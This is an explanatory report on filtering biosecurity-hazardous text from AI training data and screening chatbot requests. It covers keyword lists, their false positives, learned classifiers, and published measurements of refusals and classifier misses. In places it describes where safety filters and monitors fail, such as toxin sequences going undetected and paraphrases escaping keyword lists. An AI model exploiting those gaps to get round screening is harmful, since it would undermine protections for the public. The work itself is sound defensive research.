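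The second test's results are worse largely because the team added only web pages that the list had already flagged. False flags rose by 6,636, which matches the 6,637 harmless pages among them, allowing for rounding. The 69% therefore does not estimate how often the list flags harmless web pages.

The 44.02% precision depends on how many such pages the team chose to add. Only 1,027 of the 7,664 added pages, about 13%, were labelled hazardous. If the team had added ten times as many pages in the same proportions, the same list's precision would have fallen to about 21%.

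The slight rise in recall has the same cause, since the 1,027 hazardous web pages could only increase recall. Likewise, *A discovery system for narrative query graphs* explains that its keyword search had a recall of 100% because all the test documents came from that search's results.

Nobody has therefore measured the list's recall on the web. That would require a sample of the documents it passed, of which there were about 375 million in the main training phase. It flagged about 34.5 million, and if 11% of those contained proxy knowledge, as the model's labels suggest, it caught about 3.9 million hazardous documents. Recall then depends on how many it missed:

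| Hazardous share of the documents that passed | Documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 38,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.75 million | 51% |

If a random sample of about 3,000 documents that passed the filter contained no hazardous ones, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the documents that passed were hazardous. That sample is much smaller than the set of roughly 75,000 flagged pages that the team had a model label.

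Some indirect evidence suggests that the list's recall was good. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model only on documents that the list had passed, then tested its proxy knowledge. When the questions did not show the answer choices together, it scored 24.44%, about the same as guessing, while a model trained on unfiltered data scored 36.34%. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, it scored 35.37%, compared with 42.97% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. The 10 points above guessing could come from documents that the list missed or from clues in the wording of the answers.

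### What keyword lists do well

Keyword filtering is fast and takes little computing power. Standard algorithms search for thousands of terms in a single pass through a text, so a list of 6,000 takes little longer than a list of 60. The search runs on ordinary processors and is easy to divide among many machines. O'Brien and colleagues describe the computation and delay as trivial compared with those of a machine-learning model, which is why they used the list to decide which documents needed to go through a classifier.

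It is also easy to see why a list flagged a document, because the software can report the exact words that matched. A biologist with no programming experience can read the list and object to an entry. If the developer has stored each document's matches, removing a bad term and recalculating the error rates takes minutes and requires no retraining.

Outsiders can audit a list too. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran several harmful-language filters on web text and reported the five most frequent matches for the word lists. They also found that both the lists and the classifiers affected women more than any other group. Auditors can check any filter's results this way, but with a word list they can also trace a problem to particular entries.

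All this assumes that the developer publishes the list or at least shows it to an auditor. The WMDP team did not release the keywords it used to choose the harmless set of papers, so outsiders cannot check which papers those keywords excluded.

### Where the measured recall may not hold

Recall was probably as high as 98% partly because the list's terms came from the same collection as the test papers, though from a different part of it.

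Rewritten documents make up three-quarters of the hazardous documents in the first test (7,338 of 9,782), but they add less variety than that share suggests. The model was instructed to keep all technical terminology when it turned a paper into an article or a lecture, and those terms are what the list matches. The test is therefore a poor measure of how well the list catches paraphrases, such as an account in everyday language or an older text that uses different names. A better test would have specialists write about the same subjects for different readers, without seeing the list.

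Lee and colleagues use keywords in a way that could help find hazardous text that contains none of them. They took sentences that matched their molecular biology patterns and others that matched 13 clinical patterns, converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and averaged the lists in each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and any sentence can be scored by how far it points that way. At the threshold they chose, this marked 40.5% of the hazardous collection. They used the marks to train a model and did not report precision or recall for the scores, so it is unclear how well the method would work as a filter.

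O'Brien and colleagues built and tested their list on English text, which leaves a gap for other languages. Latin species names are often the same in French or Spanish, so an English list will catch some papers in those languages, but the words for diseases, methods and equipment usually differ. In Chinese or Arabic, even the species name may be in another script. Translating the list would help, but each language would need its own test set, because a translated term may have a common everyday meaning.

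Keyword lists can miss biological hazards that aren't written in words. *TheBioCollection* (2026) describes a training collection that holds DNA, proteins and molecules alongside text. A protein record may be a string of letters, one for each of the protein's building blocks, with no organism name or description for a keyword to match. Models learn from such data. After training on the collection together with general scientific and web text, a model's score for designing proteins from written descriptions rose from 0.243 to 0.522.

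Filtering this material means selecting sequences, the subject of *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). If each record has a reliable label for its source organism, a developer can filter by label, which is still a way of using a list. The 98% was measured on scientific papers, so it doesn't show how well filtering by label works.

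## Finding what a keyword list wrongly flags

O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list wrongly flagged about 53% of the harmless documents in their test on scientific papers. That rate doesn't identify which of the list's 6,178 terms caused the false positives, so someone has to read a sample of the flagged texts to find out.

### Auditing the flags

An audit of a keyword list has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of flagged texts and have a biologist label each one as hazardous or harmless.
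2. Record which terms matched in each text and what type of document it is.
3. Calculate the precision of each term, meaning the share of flagged texts containing it that are hazardous.
4. Remove or narrow the terms with the lowest precision.
5. Measure recall again, on hazardous texts that played no part in the first four steps.

Before anyone has labelled any text, a developer can find where to start by counting how many flags each term triggers. *Alignment Pretraining* gives these counts for the top 20 terms on its list.

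A term's precision isn't enough to decide whether to remove it. The developer also needs to know how many hazardous texts would escape without it. Here are invented results for a sample of 400 flagged texts, 60 of them hazardous:

| Term | Flagged texts containing it | Hazardous ones | Precision | Hazardous texts lost if the term goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taq DNA polymerase | 120 | 6 | 5% | 0 |
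| vector | 90 | 9 | 10% | 2 |
| filovirus | 25 | 15 | 60% | 7 |

If the developer removes the enzyme from the list, the filter still catches all six hazardous texts that mention it, because they contain enough other listed terms. Without "vector", the filter misses 2 of the 60 hazardous texts, so the developer might try "viral vector" instead.

Medical librarians have long dealt with false positives from keyword lists, in the form of irrelevant papers returned by database searches. *Identifying observational studies of surgical interventions in MEDLINE and EMBASE* describes calculating precision and recall for each term, then removing each term to see whether recall fell. It is safest to test each removal on the already shortened list, because two terms that catch the same texts can each look redundant, and removing both would lose those texts.

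The sample should cover the range of texts the filter will process. Levay and Finnegan (2024) describe such a sample in *The NICE search filters for treating and managing COVID-19*. Working for NICE, the UK body that writes treatment guidelines, they checked a search that returned more than 350,000 records from one database alone. They took the records added on April 28 in each of four years, so the sample would reflect changes in vocabulary during the pandemic. Of the 3,273 records, 291 were irrelevant, including a review of how students adapted to online learning.

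They then counted the words and phrases in those 291 records, but changed nothing as a result. "Covid pandemic" appeared 135 times in the abstracts, but excluding it would have lost relevant papers too. Another 26 records were about other coronaviruses, but they couldn't drop "coronavirus" because it is part of the disease's full name.

*Development of a heart failure filter for Medline* reports a similar limit. Of the first 200 records its search returned, 50 were irrelevant, and 26 of those had "heart failure" in the text or as a subject heading. An audit can't remove that term because a heart failure filter needs it.

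Newer rules have more room for improvement. *Development and validation of an automated emergency department-based syndromic surveillance system* (Bouchouar, Hetman and Hanley, 2021) describes keyword rules for spotting signs of outbreaks in hospital notes in Yukon, Canada. After two epidemiologists checked the flagged notes and the team revised the rules, precision rose from 48.8–89.5%, depending on the syndrome, to 62.5–94.1%. Because they checked only flagged notes, it is unclear whether recall fell.

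Grouping errors by document type can reveal problems that a list of terms does not. O'Brien and colleagues examined random samples, source by source, of the documents they had removed from the last phase of training. Most of those from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless, including a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. In other sources, they found a news report on oil prices and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament, both of which mentioned COVID-19. The keyword list and the classifier used as a second check had both flagged these examples.

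### One hundred terms from a real list

O'Brien and colleagues printed a random sample of 100 terms from their list. They can be sorted roughly as follows:

| Group | Approximate number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory supplies and methods | 20 | Taq DNA polymerase, T4 DNA ligase, Dulbecco's modified Eagle medium, bioinformatics |
| Clinical vocabulary | 12 | immunosuppressive therapies, microcephaly, elvitegravir |
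| Immune system and cell biology | 20 | memory B cells, complement activation, hematopoiesis |
| Viruses and viral vectors | 20 | filoviruses, Newcastle disease virus, AAV2/8 |
| Everything else | 28 | biotypes, entry/fusion, antimicrobial surfaces |

Dulbecco's medium is a standard liquid for growing animal cells. Bioinformatics is the use of computers to study biological data. Microcephaly is an abnormally small head, usually present from birth. Elvitegravir is an HIV drug. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen terms are laboratory supplies and methods, the 95% interval for their share of the whole list is 13% to 29%, or roughly 800 to 1,800 terms.

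These terms passed all three steps that produced the list. The instruction to extract terms "rare or nonexistent outside of scientific literature" excludes everyday words but allows nearly all the vocabulary of harmless biology.

The relevance check kept a term if it matched any one criterion, and the language model had to answer without giving any reasoning. Virologists use Taq polymerase, so a model that considers the term alone can reasonably label it as related to work on pathogens. That label would not reflect how much more often other biologists use the enzyme.

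The last step was the 40% frequency cut-off. Only about a fifth of the papers compared were hazardous, so under the more plausible reading of the cut-off, a term had to be about 2.6 times as common in hazardous papers as in general biology papers.

That is less strict than it sounds, because the comparison included no hospital notes or student reports. "Microcephaly" is common in papers on Zika virus, which can cause it in babies, so it may look like a virology term, but a filter that includes it would wrongly flag medical records. Very rare terms also pass easily. A staining kit's name scores 100% if it appears in one hazardous paper and no general ones.

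### Why harmless text matches

Some words have several meanings:

| Word | Meaning that the list's author wants | Other meanings |
|---|---|---|
| vector | a virus or plasmid that carries genes into cells | an insect that spreads disease; a quantity with a direction |
| agent | a pathogen or toxin | a cancer drug; a piece of AI software |
| culture | microbes grown in a laboratory | a hospital blood test; the customs of a people |
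| synthesis | making DNA or a chemical | a cell's own production of protein; a review that combines studies |

Lee and colleagues' patterns include "vector" and "synthesis" as standalone terms. This probably did little harm because they searched only the hazardous WMDP papers, where "vector" rarely has its mathematical meaning. On the open web, the same patterns would match pages about graphics software and music. The clinical patterns include "WHO", for the World Health Organization, which also matches the word "who" if the software ignores capitals.

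Abbreviations cause similar errors. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, examined about 3,500 science grants that aides to US Senator Ted Cruz had identified by searching for 699 terms associated with diversity and left-wing politics. The search had apparently flagged one grant, for sensors to detect infectious diseases, because it contained "POC", which can mean "people of color" but here meant "point of care". The aides had tried to allow for different meanings, but they did not read every grant.

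ProPublica also found a flood-prevention project whose keyword matches may have come from the funder's standard description of its programme, which appeared in more than two dozen other grants on the list. Biology papers also contain standard text, such as statements about laboratory containment, and one such paragraph repeated across papers could trigger thousands of false flags.

Keyword lists can wrongly flag defensive work because it uses the same words as the threat it addresses. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of paired biology tasks for AI systems, includes one on finding small protein fragments that bind to a cobra toxin. The task resembles antivenom development, but any list that contains "toxin" would flag it, and such words can also trigger the classifiers on deployed models. People who develop vaccines or diagnostic tests also have to name the pathogen they are working against.

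Safety documents can contain even more listed terms. A training manual for a high-containment laboratory may name dozens of pathogens and explain how to dispose of waste. The US government's list of select agents probably has more matches per hundred words than almost any research paper, but it describes no methods.

Some listed toxins are also medicines or closely related to one. The select agent list includes certain conotoxins, which come from the venom of cone snails, and the painkiller ziconotide is a synthetic version of a different conotoxin. A keyword list that contains "conotoxin" will flag papers about both. Botulinum toxin, a more common example, is also on the select agent list, and doctors inject it to relax muscles.

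### A clinic note

Here is an invented note about a patient with spasticity, a stiffness of the muscles that often follows a stroke:

> Seen in spasticity clinic six months after stroke. Botulinum toxin type A injected into left forearm, third treatment. No trouble swallowing after last dose. Culture from heel wound negative. Continue physiotherapy, review in 12 weeks.

Suppose the keyword list contains "botulinum toxin", "toxin" and "culture". The result depends on how the software counts:

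| Rule | Terms counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any match | botulinum toxin, toxin, culture | Flagged |
| Two different terms | botulinum toxin, toxin, culture | Flagged |
| Two different terms, ignoring any term inside a longer match | botulinum toxin, culture | Flagged |
| The same, with "culture" narrowed to "cell culture" | botulinum toxin | Not flagged |

Without the third rule, a single mention of the medicine counts as two matches, so overlapping entries weaken any list's two-match rule. Narrowing "culture" stops the filter from flagging this note, but the filter may now miss a hazardous text in which the bare word was one of only two matches.

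Removing "botulinum toxin" from the list would clear the note as well, but the term is needed to flag other texts. The term's precision is almost certainly close to zero in the records of a spasticity clinic and much higher in a collection of microbiology papers. If the software has access to each text's source, the developer can ignore the term in clinical records and keep it everywhere else. This lowers recall only for hazardous text in clinical records, which is presumably rare.

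### What pruning does for long documents

Removing bad terms helps short documents much more than long ones. Suppose that each sentence of harmless text has a chance p of containing a listed term, that these matches are independent, and that the filter flags a document with two or more. For a document of n sentences, the chance of a false flag is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

| Chance of a harmless match per sentence | 20-sentence clinic note flagged | 300-sentence paper flagged |
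|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 80% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 3.7% |

At 1%, the average paper has three harmless matches, so most papers exceed the limit. If an audit halves the harmless matches, false flags on clinic notes fall by almost three-quarters, but the filter still flags 44% of papers. Pruning would have to remove nine-tenths of the harmless matches to bring the share of papers flagged below 4%.

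The developer could instead keep the list and require more matches. At a false-match rate of 1% per sentence, at least eight matches are needed to make false flags as rare for the paper as for the note. Almost no short text contains eight different listed terms, so applying that threshold to every text would miss most hazardous notes and questions.

### Three lists from narrow to broad

Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, compared three keyword lists of increasing size: a compact list designed for high precision, a human-chosen list of biosafety terms, and a comprehensive combined list. They first applied the lists to CORD-19, an open collection of coronavirus research papers. The compact list removed 0.46% of the records, the human-chosen list 20.87% and the comprehensive list 70.40%.

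These percentages are not false-positive rates, because nobody had labelled the papers. But most of the collection is presumably harmless, because publishers and researchers assembled it to help scientists respond to the pandemic. A developer who used the comprehensive list to filter training data would lose most of this literature.

Meng and Zhang also tested the lists on 60 labelled prompts, half of them harmful and half safe:

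| List | Harmful prompts blocked | Recall | Safe prompts blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 13 of 30 | 0.433 | 1 of 30 | 0.033 |
| Human-chosen | 18 of 30 | 0.600 | 2 of 30 | 0.067 |
| Comprehensive | 22 of 30 | 0.733 | 13 of 30 | 0.433 |

The human-chosen list blocked five more harmful prompts than the compact list, and one more safe prompt. The comprehensive list blocked another four harmful prompts but also 11 more safe ones, and it still missed 8 of the 30 harmful prompts. Making a list longer to raise recall can therefore block many more safe prompts, and recall may still be too low.

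With 30 prompts of each kind, the false-positive rates are rough estimates. The 95% interval for the human-chosen list's rate is 0.8% to 22%, which covers almost all of the compact list's interval of 0.1% to 17%. The comprehensive list's interval is 25% to 63%, so its higher rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

The filter also used fuzzy matching, which accepts text close to a listed term, and blocked any prompt that scored at least 87 out of 100. The method compares the shorter string with the most similar stretch of the longer one, so "pricing" would score 100 against "ricin", an error that whole-word matching prevents. Meng and Zhang did not report results without fuzzy matching, so some of the false positives may come from the matching method rather than the lists.

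### What each remedy costs in recall

A developer can test any change to a filter by running the old and new versions on the same texts and reading the ones that only the old version flagged. Any hazardous texts among them are ones the new version misses. *What evidence exists on the links between natural climate solutions* describes a similar check on 500 records that a search would have dropped because of its exclusion words. Fewer than 1% of them were relevant.

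Whether it is acceptable for 1% of released documents to be hazardous depends on the totals. O'Brien and colleagues' list flagged about 34.5 million documents, of which perhaps 3.9 million contained proxy knowledge. Suppose a new rule released 10 million of the flagged documents, and 1% of those were hazardous. The filter would then miss 100,000 hazardous documents, about 2.6% of those it had caught. Its precision would rise from about 11% to about 15.5%, which is still poor, but many developers would accept that trade.

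A developer can give a suspect term less weight instead of removing it. *EGS* (2026), which describes a safety filter for educational chatbots, reports that "hate speech" and "commit crimes" had high risk scores even though students ask legitimate questions about both. *EGS* removed some such terms and gave others less weight. In a biology list, laboratory supplies might count as 0.2 of a match and pathogens as 1, and the filter might flag any text that scores 2 or more. The sentence about cloning the insulin gene, which mentions two listed enzymes, would then score 0.4 and pass. But the filter would also miss any hazardous text that had reached two matches only because it mentioned a common enzyme.

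**Proximity rules** flag a text only if two words appear close together, such as "toxin" within five words of "purify". They would not flag the clinic note. According to *Searching for studies*, a guide for writers of research reviews, such rules find more than an exact phrase does and are more precise than requiring both words anywhere in the text. But they miss some texts that the looser requirement would catch, because writers often name a substance once and then call it "it" for the rest of the paragraph.

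The software may also ignore sentence breaks. *Relemed* points out that the proximity search in Ovid, a service for searching medical databases, treats the last word of one sentence as adjacent to the first word of the next. A search for "toxin" near "purify" would match "The sample contained no toxin. Purify the water before use."

An exclusion rule cancels a flag if the text contains a word typical of harmless documents. Davies, Goh and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Development and validation of a MEDLINE search filter/hedge for degenerative cervical myelopathy*, which describes a search for papers on a disease of the neck. "Cervical" can refer to the neck or the cervix, and many papers concerned other spinal conditions. Excluding papers that named other conditions also removed relevant ones, because their abstracts listed those conditions as reasons for leaving patients out of the study.

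Davies and colleagues solved the problem by excluding papers only on the basis of their subject headings, the labels that indexers assign to each paper. This cut the results by 30%, from 15,827 to 11,033, without losing any relevant paper in the sets they used for development. Web pages and chatbot requests have no such labels, so the method would work only on indexed collections.

Choosing exclusion words carefully reduces the loss of relevant records but may not eliminate it. In *Search strategies to identify reports on “off-label” drug use in EMBASE*, the exclusion words were common in irrelevant records and rare in relevant ones, but recall still fell slightly. A safer design checks for both relevant and irrelevant content. A standard search for medical trials excludes papers indexed under animals unless they are also indexed under humans. A biology filter could similarly ignore clinical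 vocabulary only when nothing else in the text matches. Small losses also add up, and *Boolean versus ranked querying for biomedical systematic reviews* found that too many restrictions can eliminate many relevant documents.

A density threshold that required an average of two matches per 20 sentences would flag a 300-sentence paper only if it had at least 30 matches, so it would miss a paper with 10 matches on one hazardous page and the usual three elsewhere.

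Overlapping windows would catch that page. If each sentence in a harmless paper has a 1% chance of containing a match, applying the two-match rule to every run of 20 consecutive sentences would flag about 35% of harmless 300-sentence papers, compared with 80% when the rule covers the whole paper. It would miss additional hazardous texts only when their matches are so spread out that no 20-sentence run contains two. The false-positive rate would still be too high for most uses, and lowering it with keywords alone would mean removing more terms or missing more hazardous texts.

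## Training a learned classifier

A learned classifier can use evidence that a text is harmless as well as evidence that it is hazardous, whereas a keyword list only uses the latter. In the clinic note about botulinum toxin, the words "stroke" and "physiotherapy" make it much more likely that the toxin is a medicine. A classifier trained on enough labelled notes will learn this without anyone writing an exclusion rule.

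Training works in much the same way for most classifiers. The developer supplies texts with a label y, which is 1 for hazardous and 0 for harmless. The classifier gives each text a score p between 0 and 1, and a formula called cross-entropy loss penalises scores that are far from the label:

Loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

A hazardous text with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. The training software adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, in small steps that reduce the total loss. If the labels mark every text that mentions a pathogen as hazardous, the classifier will learn to do the same.

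### Three types, from cheapest to most expensive

The cheapest type is a word-count model. It counts the words and short phrases in a text, multiplies each count by a learned weight, and adds up the results. Here are invented weights for the clinic note:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| botulinum toxin | +2.5 |
| culture | +0.3 |
| stroke | −1.5 |
| physiotherapy | −2.0 |
| Starting value for every text | −1.0 |
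| Total | −1.7 |

The function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the total to a score between 0 and 1, here 0.15.

A word-count model learns only from its labelled training texts, so it usually needs thousands of them, and it has no weight for a word they don't contain. With enough examples it can do well. *Using Machine Learning and Natural Language Processing to Review and Classify the Medical Literature on Cancer Susceptibility Genes* (2019) describes one that identified abstracts about the cancer risk of inherited mutations. The team labelled 3,740 abstracts, used 60% for training and kept 20% for the final test. On that test, the word-count model was right 89.53% of the time and a neural network 88.95%, a difference of about four abstracts. The neural network was much simpler than today's language models.

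Word counts lose most of the information in word order. "The virus killed the cells" and "The cells killed the virus" contain the same words, so a model that counts single words gives them the same score. Counting pairs of adjacent words distinguishes these two sentences but doesn't help when the related words are far apart.

A small fine-tuned language model, like the ModernBERT classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, takes the surrounding words into account, so it can treat "vector" differently in a page on graphics software and in a paper on gene therapy. The developer takes a model already trained to predict words in a large body of text and trains it further on labelled examples. The model can therefore recognise a synonym that is in none of the labelled examples, if the word appeared in its earlier training text. A few hundred labelled texts can be enough for a narrow task, though *Deep Ignorance*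 used almost 200,000. Running the model takes orders of magnitude more computation than counting words.

The most expensive option is a large language model with written rules. The developer puts a definition and the text into a prompt and asks for a label. This requires labelled examples only for testing, and the developer can change the definition by editing the prompt. The rules can also cover features that word weights cannot capture, such as whether a text gives steps that a beginner could follow.

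*Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) estimates a classifier's errors from only 300 hand-labelled abstracts. A large model sorted abstracts into biology and other subjects, and the three authors then labelled 150 from each group. The model was right about 142 of the 150 it had called biology, a precision of 94.7%. It had wrongly rejected 16 of the other 150, which implies that it missed about 1,700 biology abstracts among the 15,651 it rejected.

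Even large models can miss toxic protein sequences. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave five large models 631 answers that Gemini 3 Flash had produced to requests for toxin proteins. Specialised software rated the sequences in 320 of the answers as both plausible proteins and probably toxic. The best of the five models identified 56 of these, with 49 false alarms, and none of the others identified more than four. The instructions were minimal, so better ones might have helped, but predicting toxicity requires calculations that a language model does not perform when it reads a sequence.

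### Anthropic's comparison of filters

The three types appear together in a study from Anthropic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a language model's training data. They mention six methods but list five, two of them in more than one version:

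| Method | How it scores a document | Relative cost | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named-entity matching | Density of names from a list of hazardous items | Lowest | Not measured |
| FastText | Learned weights for words and word pairs | Very low | Lower than 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Small language model trained on labelled texts | Moderate | 0.94 |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules | High | 0.96 |
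| Holdout loss | Difference between two models' predictions | High | Lower than 0.94 |

Holdout loss uses an ordinary language model and one specialised in hazardous documents, through extra training or examples in its prompt. Both predict the document word by word. If the specialised model predicts it much better, the document probably resembles the hazardous ones. On a hazardous document, for example, the ordinary model might be as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, and the specialised model as if it were choosing among 8. On an unrelated document, such as a soup recipe, the two numbers would be about the same.

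Chen and colleagues did not calculate F1 for named-entity matching because they had designed the list to catch only some kinds of harm. The F1 scores therefore don't show how much better a classifier is than a list.

The test documents were also artificial. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the harmless ones by answering harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models. A version of the same model without safety training wrote the hazardous ones by answering questions from the WMDP benchmark. Because models wrote both kinds, a classifier can't succeed just by recognising machine writing. But the two exams differ in subject, so a classifier can sort many of the documents correctly by telling general science from weapons-related science. The best method also relied on the model that had written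 the harmless documents.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training collection, so the team used the small fine-tuned classifier. To test whether either of two additions improved it, they trained language models from scratch on the filtered data. This is a much better test than F1 because it uses real documents and measures what the filter is meant to achieve.

Adding named-entity matching, so that either method could flag a document, did not consistently improve results. The classifier may already have caught most of the documents that contained the listed names.

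Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step made the results worse. A model trained on the data this filter kept scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The small rise may be noise, but the filter clearly failed to remove the text that mattered, even though it included the method with the best F1. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that labelled examples convey a subtle definition of harm better than a prompt does. If the second step had to confirm each flag, it could only clear flagged documents, and any hazardous text it wrongly cleared went back into the training data.

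The small classifier alone gave the best results. At the threshold the team selected, accuracy on hazardous questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin over guessing fell by one-third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Some of the remaining margin may reflect clues in the wording of the answers rather than hazardous knowledge. The result covers several kinds of weapon, so it is not an estimate for biology alone.

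At that threshold, the team found no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, chemistry and biology, mathematics, computer code or prose. Performance on chemistry and biology fell most when the filter was too aggressive, and the mathematics results were noisy. Each filtered collection had as many documents as the unfiltered one, because the team drew replacements from a larger pool. A developer without spare documents might see a larger drop in performance.

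The team chose the threshold of 0.939 after comparing results at several values, so the trade-off may look slightly better than it would on new exams. O'Brien and colleagues' lower threshold of 0.0105 does not necessarily make their classifier more cautious, because two classifiers can rank documents identically and still give them very different scores.

Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched what the team wanted to remove. That supports the filter's precision but not its recall, and they gave no numbers.

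### From written rules to a trained classifier

The small classifier in that study came from a method that combines written rules with training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic turns a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language, into a classifier for requests and answers:

1. Experts or developers write categories of restricted and permitted content. In a chemistry example, purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry is allowed.
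2. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software creates more varied versions, for example by translating or paraphrasing the examples.
4. The team adds large pools of harmless requests and answers, which it collected from contractors rather than from customers.
5. The team trains a language model on all these examples.
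6. The team chooses the score at which the system blocks a text.

Anthropic can respond to a new threat, or to complaints about false positives, by editing the rules and repeating the process. It did this for Fable 5 in August 2026 and reports that biology questions switched users to the weaker model about 85% less often afterwards.

The permitted categories matter as much as the restricted ones. If none of the harmless examples mentions a pathogen, the classifier will probably learn to flag any text that does. Sharma and colleagues call the permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a downloadable classifier for many kinds of harm, gives the proportions in a collection built on this principle:

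| Type of example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless but close to a restricted category | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% |

Almost half of the examples are harmless ones that a poor classifier would flag. The developers generated them to match the harmful examples, so that vocabulary would be less useful for telling the two apart.

When a model writes synthetic training examples, any rule it misreads will produce wrong labels. If it treats "vaccine production" as restricted when the rule's author meant to allow it, the classifier will learn that mistake, and a test set generated the same way will count it as correct. Specialists need to read some of the generated examples before training begins.

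Developers set the classifier's threshold using harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set several of its classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. With 100,000 conversations, a developer would sort the scores from highest to lowest and place the threshold just below the hundredth score. Most of the hundred flagged conversations could still come from biologists.

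A classifier that screens an answer while a model is still writing it has to score the text before it is complete, and a single high score is enough to stop the answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced false alarms by averaging scores over 16 consecutive word fragments during training. Suppose one fragment has a raw score of 8 and the 15 around it each have −2. Alone, the 8 converts to a probability of 0.9997, a near-certain flag. The average of all 16 is −1.375, which converts to 0.20. In use, they replaced this average with a running one that gives more weight to recent fragments and needs less memory.

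### Refusals and running cost on real traffic

Sharma and colleagues published the first figures for this method in January 2025. Their classifiers, trained on rules about chemical weapons, increased refusals on Anthropic's chatbot by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

The latest detailed figures come from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. Cunningham and colleagues ran a new system on real traffic without letting it affect users' answers, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the additional computation at roughly 1%, though that estimate is for a different model, Claude Opus 4.0.

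Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But the two figures come from different classifiers, rules and periods. Cunningham and colleagues also measured an older design on production traffic, and the gap was much smaller:

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
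| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.050% |

By this comparison, refusals fell by about a third, while cost fell much more. The final system refused slightly more often than two intermediate systems, but it had the fewest serious failures per thousand attempts when Anthropic paid people to try to defeat it, so the extra refusals brought some protection.

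Most of the saving in computation comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses numbers a language model has already computed while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment, compared with 8 billion for a separate small language model. The probe checks all traffic and passes only about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. When used alone, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

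The 0.05% figure includes both correct and mistaken flags because nobody labelled the traffic. Anthropic's summary describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is nearly the same when almost all queries are harmless. The overall false-positive rate was therefore at most about 0.05%.

That figure is a poor guide to systems with wider rules. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, and the safeguards also covered cybersecurity, so this rate is not directly comparable with 0.05% of requests. Anthropic had also tuned the safeguards conservatively and expected them to catch harmless requests.

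### BioSafe-Guard

A classifier for a narrow task can be much smaller. Quan and colleagues built BioSafe-Guard to block requests to design toxin proteins. They fine-tuned BioLinkBERT-large, a model with 340 million weights already trained on biomedical papers, using only 600 labelled prompts. Half the prompts asked for toxins and half for harmless proteins, all based on entries in a public protein database.

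In a test on new prompts from the same source as its training data, BioSafe-Guard caught 624 of 631 hazardous prompts, a recall of 98.9% (95% interval 97.7% to 99.6%). It refused 3 of 300 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.0% (0.2% to 2.9%). Two general-purpose safety classifiers did far worse despite being more than 20 times as large. Llama Guard 3 caught 84.5% of the hazardous prompts and refused 11.3% of the harmless ones, while ShieldGemma caught 50.9% and refused 9.3%. Neither had been trained on examples of this task.

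The seven misses all involved proteins that the database lists as toxins but scientists also study for ordinary reasons, such as treating blood clots or developing antibiotics. The prompts had no explicit threat vocabulary and read like normal protein design. The three false alarms were similarly borderline prompts that were labelled harmless. One involved a protein from tick saliva that researchers use in work on blood thinners. Quan and colleagues conclude that no classifier can always tell the purpose of a request from a single prompt, which seems right for these ten cases. The "hazardous" label on the seven misses is also debatable.

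The team also trained BERT-large, a general model about the same size as BioSafe-Guard, on the same 600 prompts. On the main test it looked nearly as good as BioSafe-Guard, catching 97.5% of hazardous prompts and refusing only 0.7% of harmless ones. The team then used each classifier to screen biology exam questions for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's accuracy was 94.0% without a classifier, 93.2% with BioSafe-Guard and 55.5% with BERT-large. If the blocked questions were about as easy as the rest, BERT-large blocked about 41% of the exam questions.

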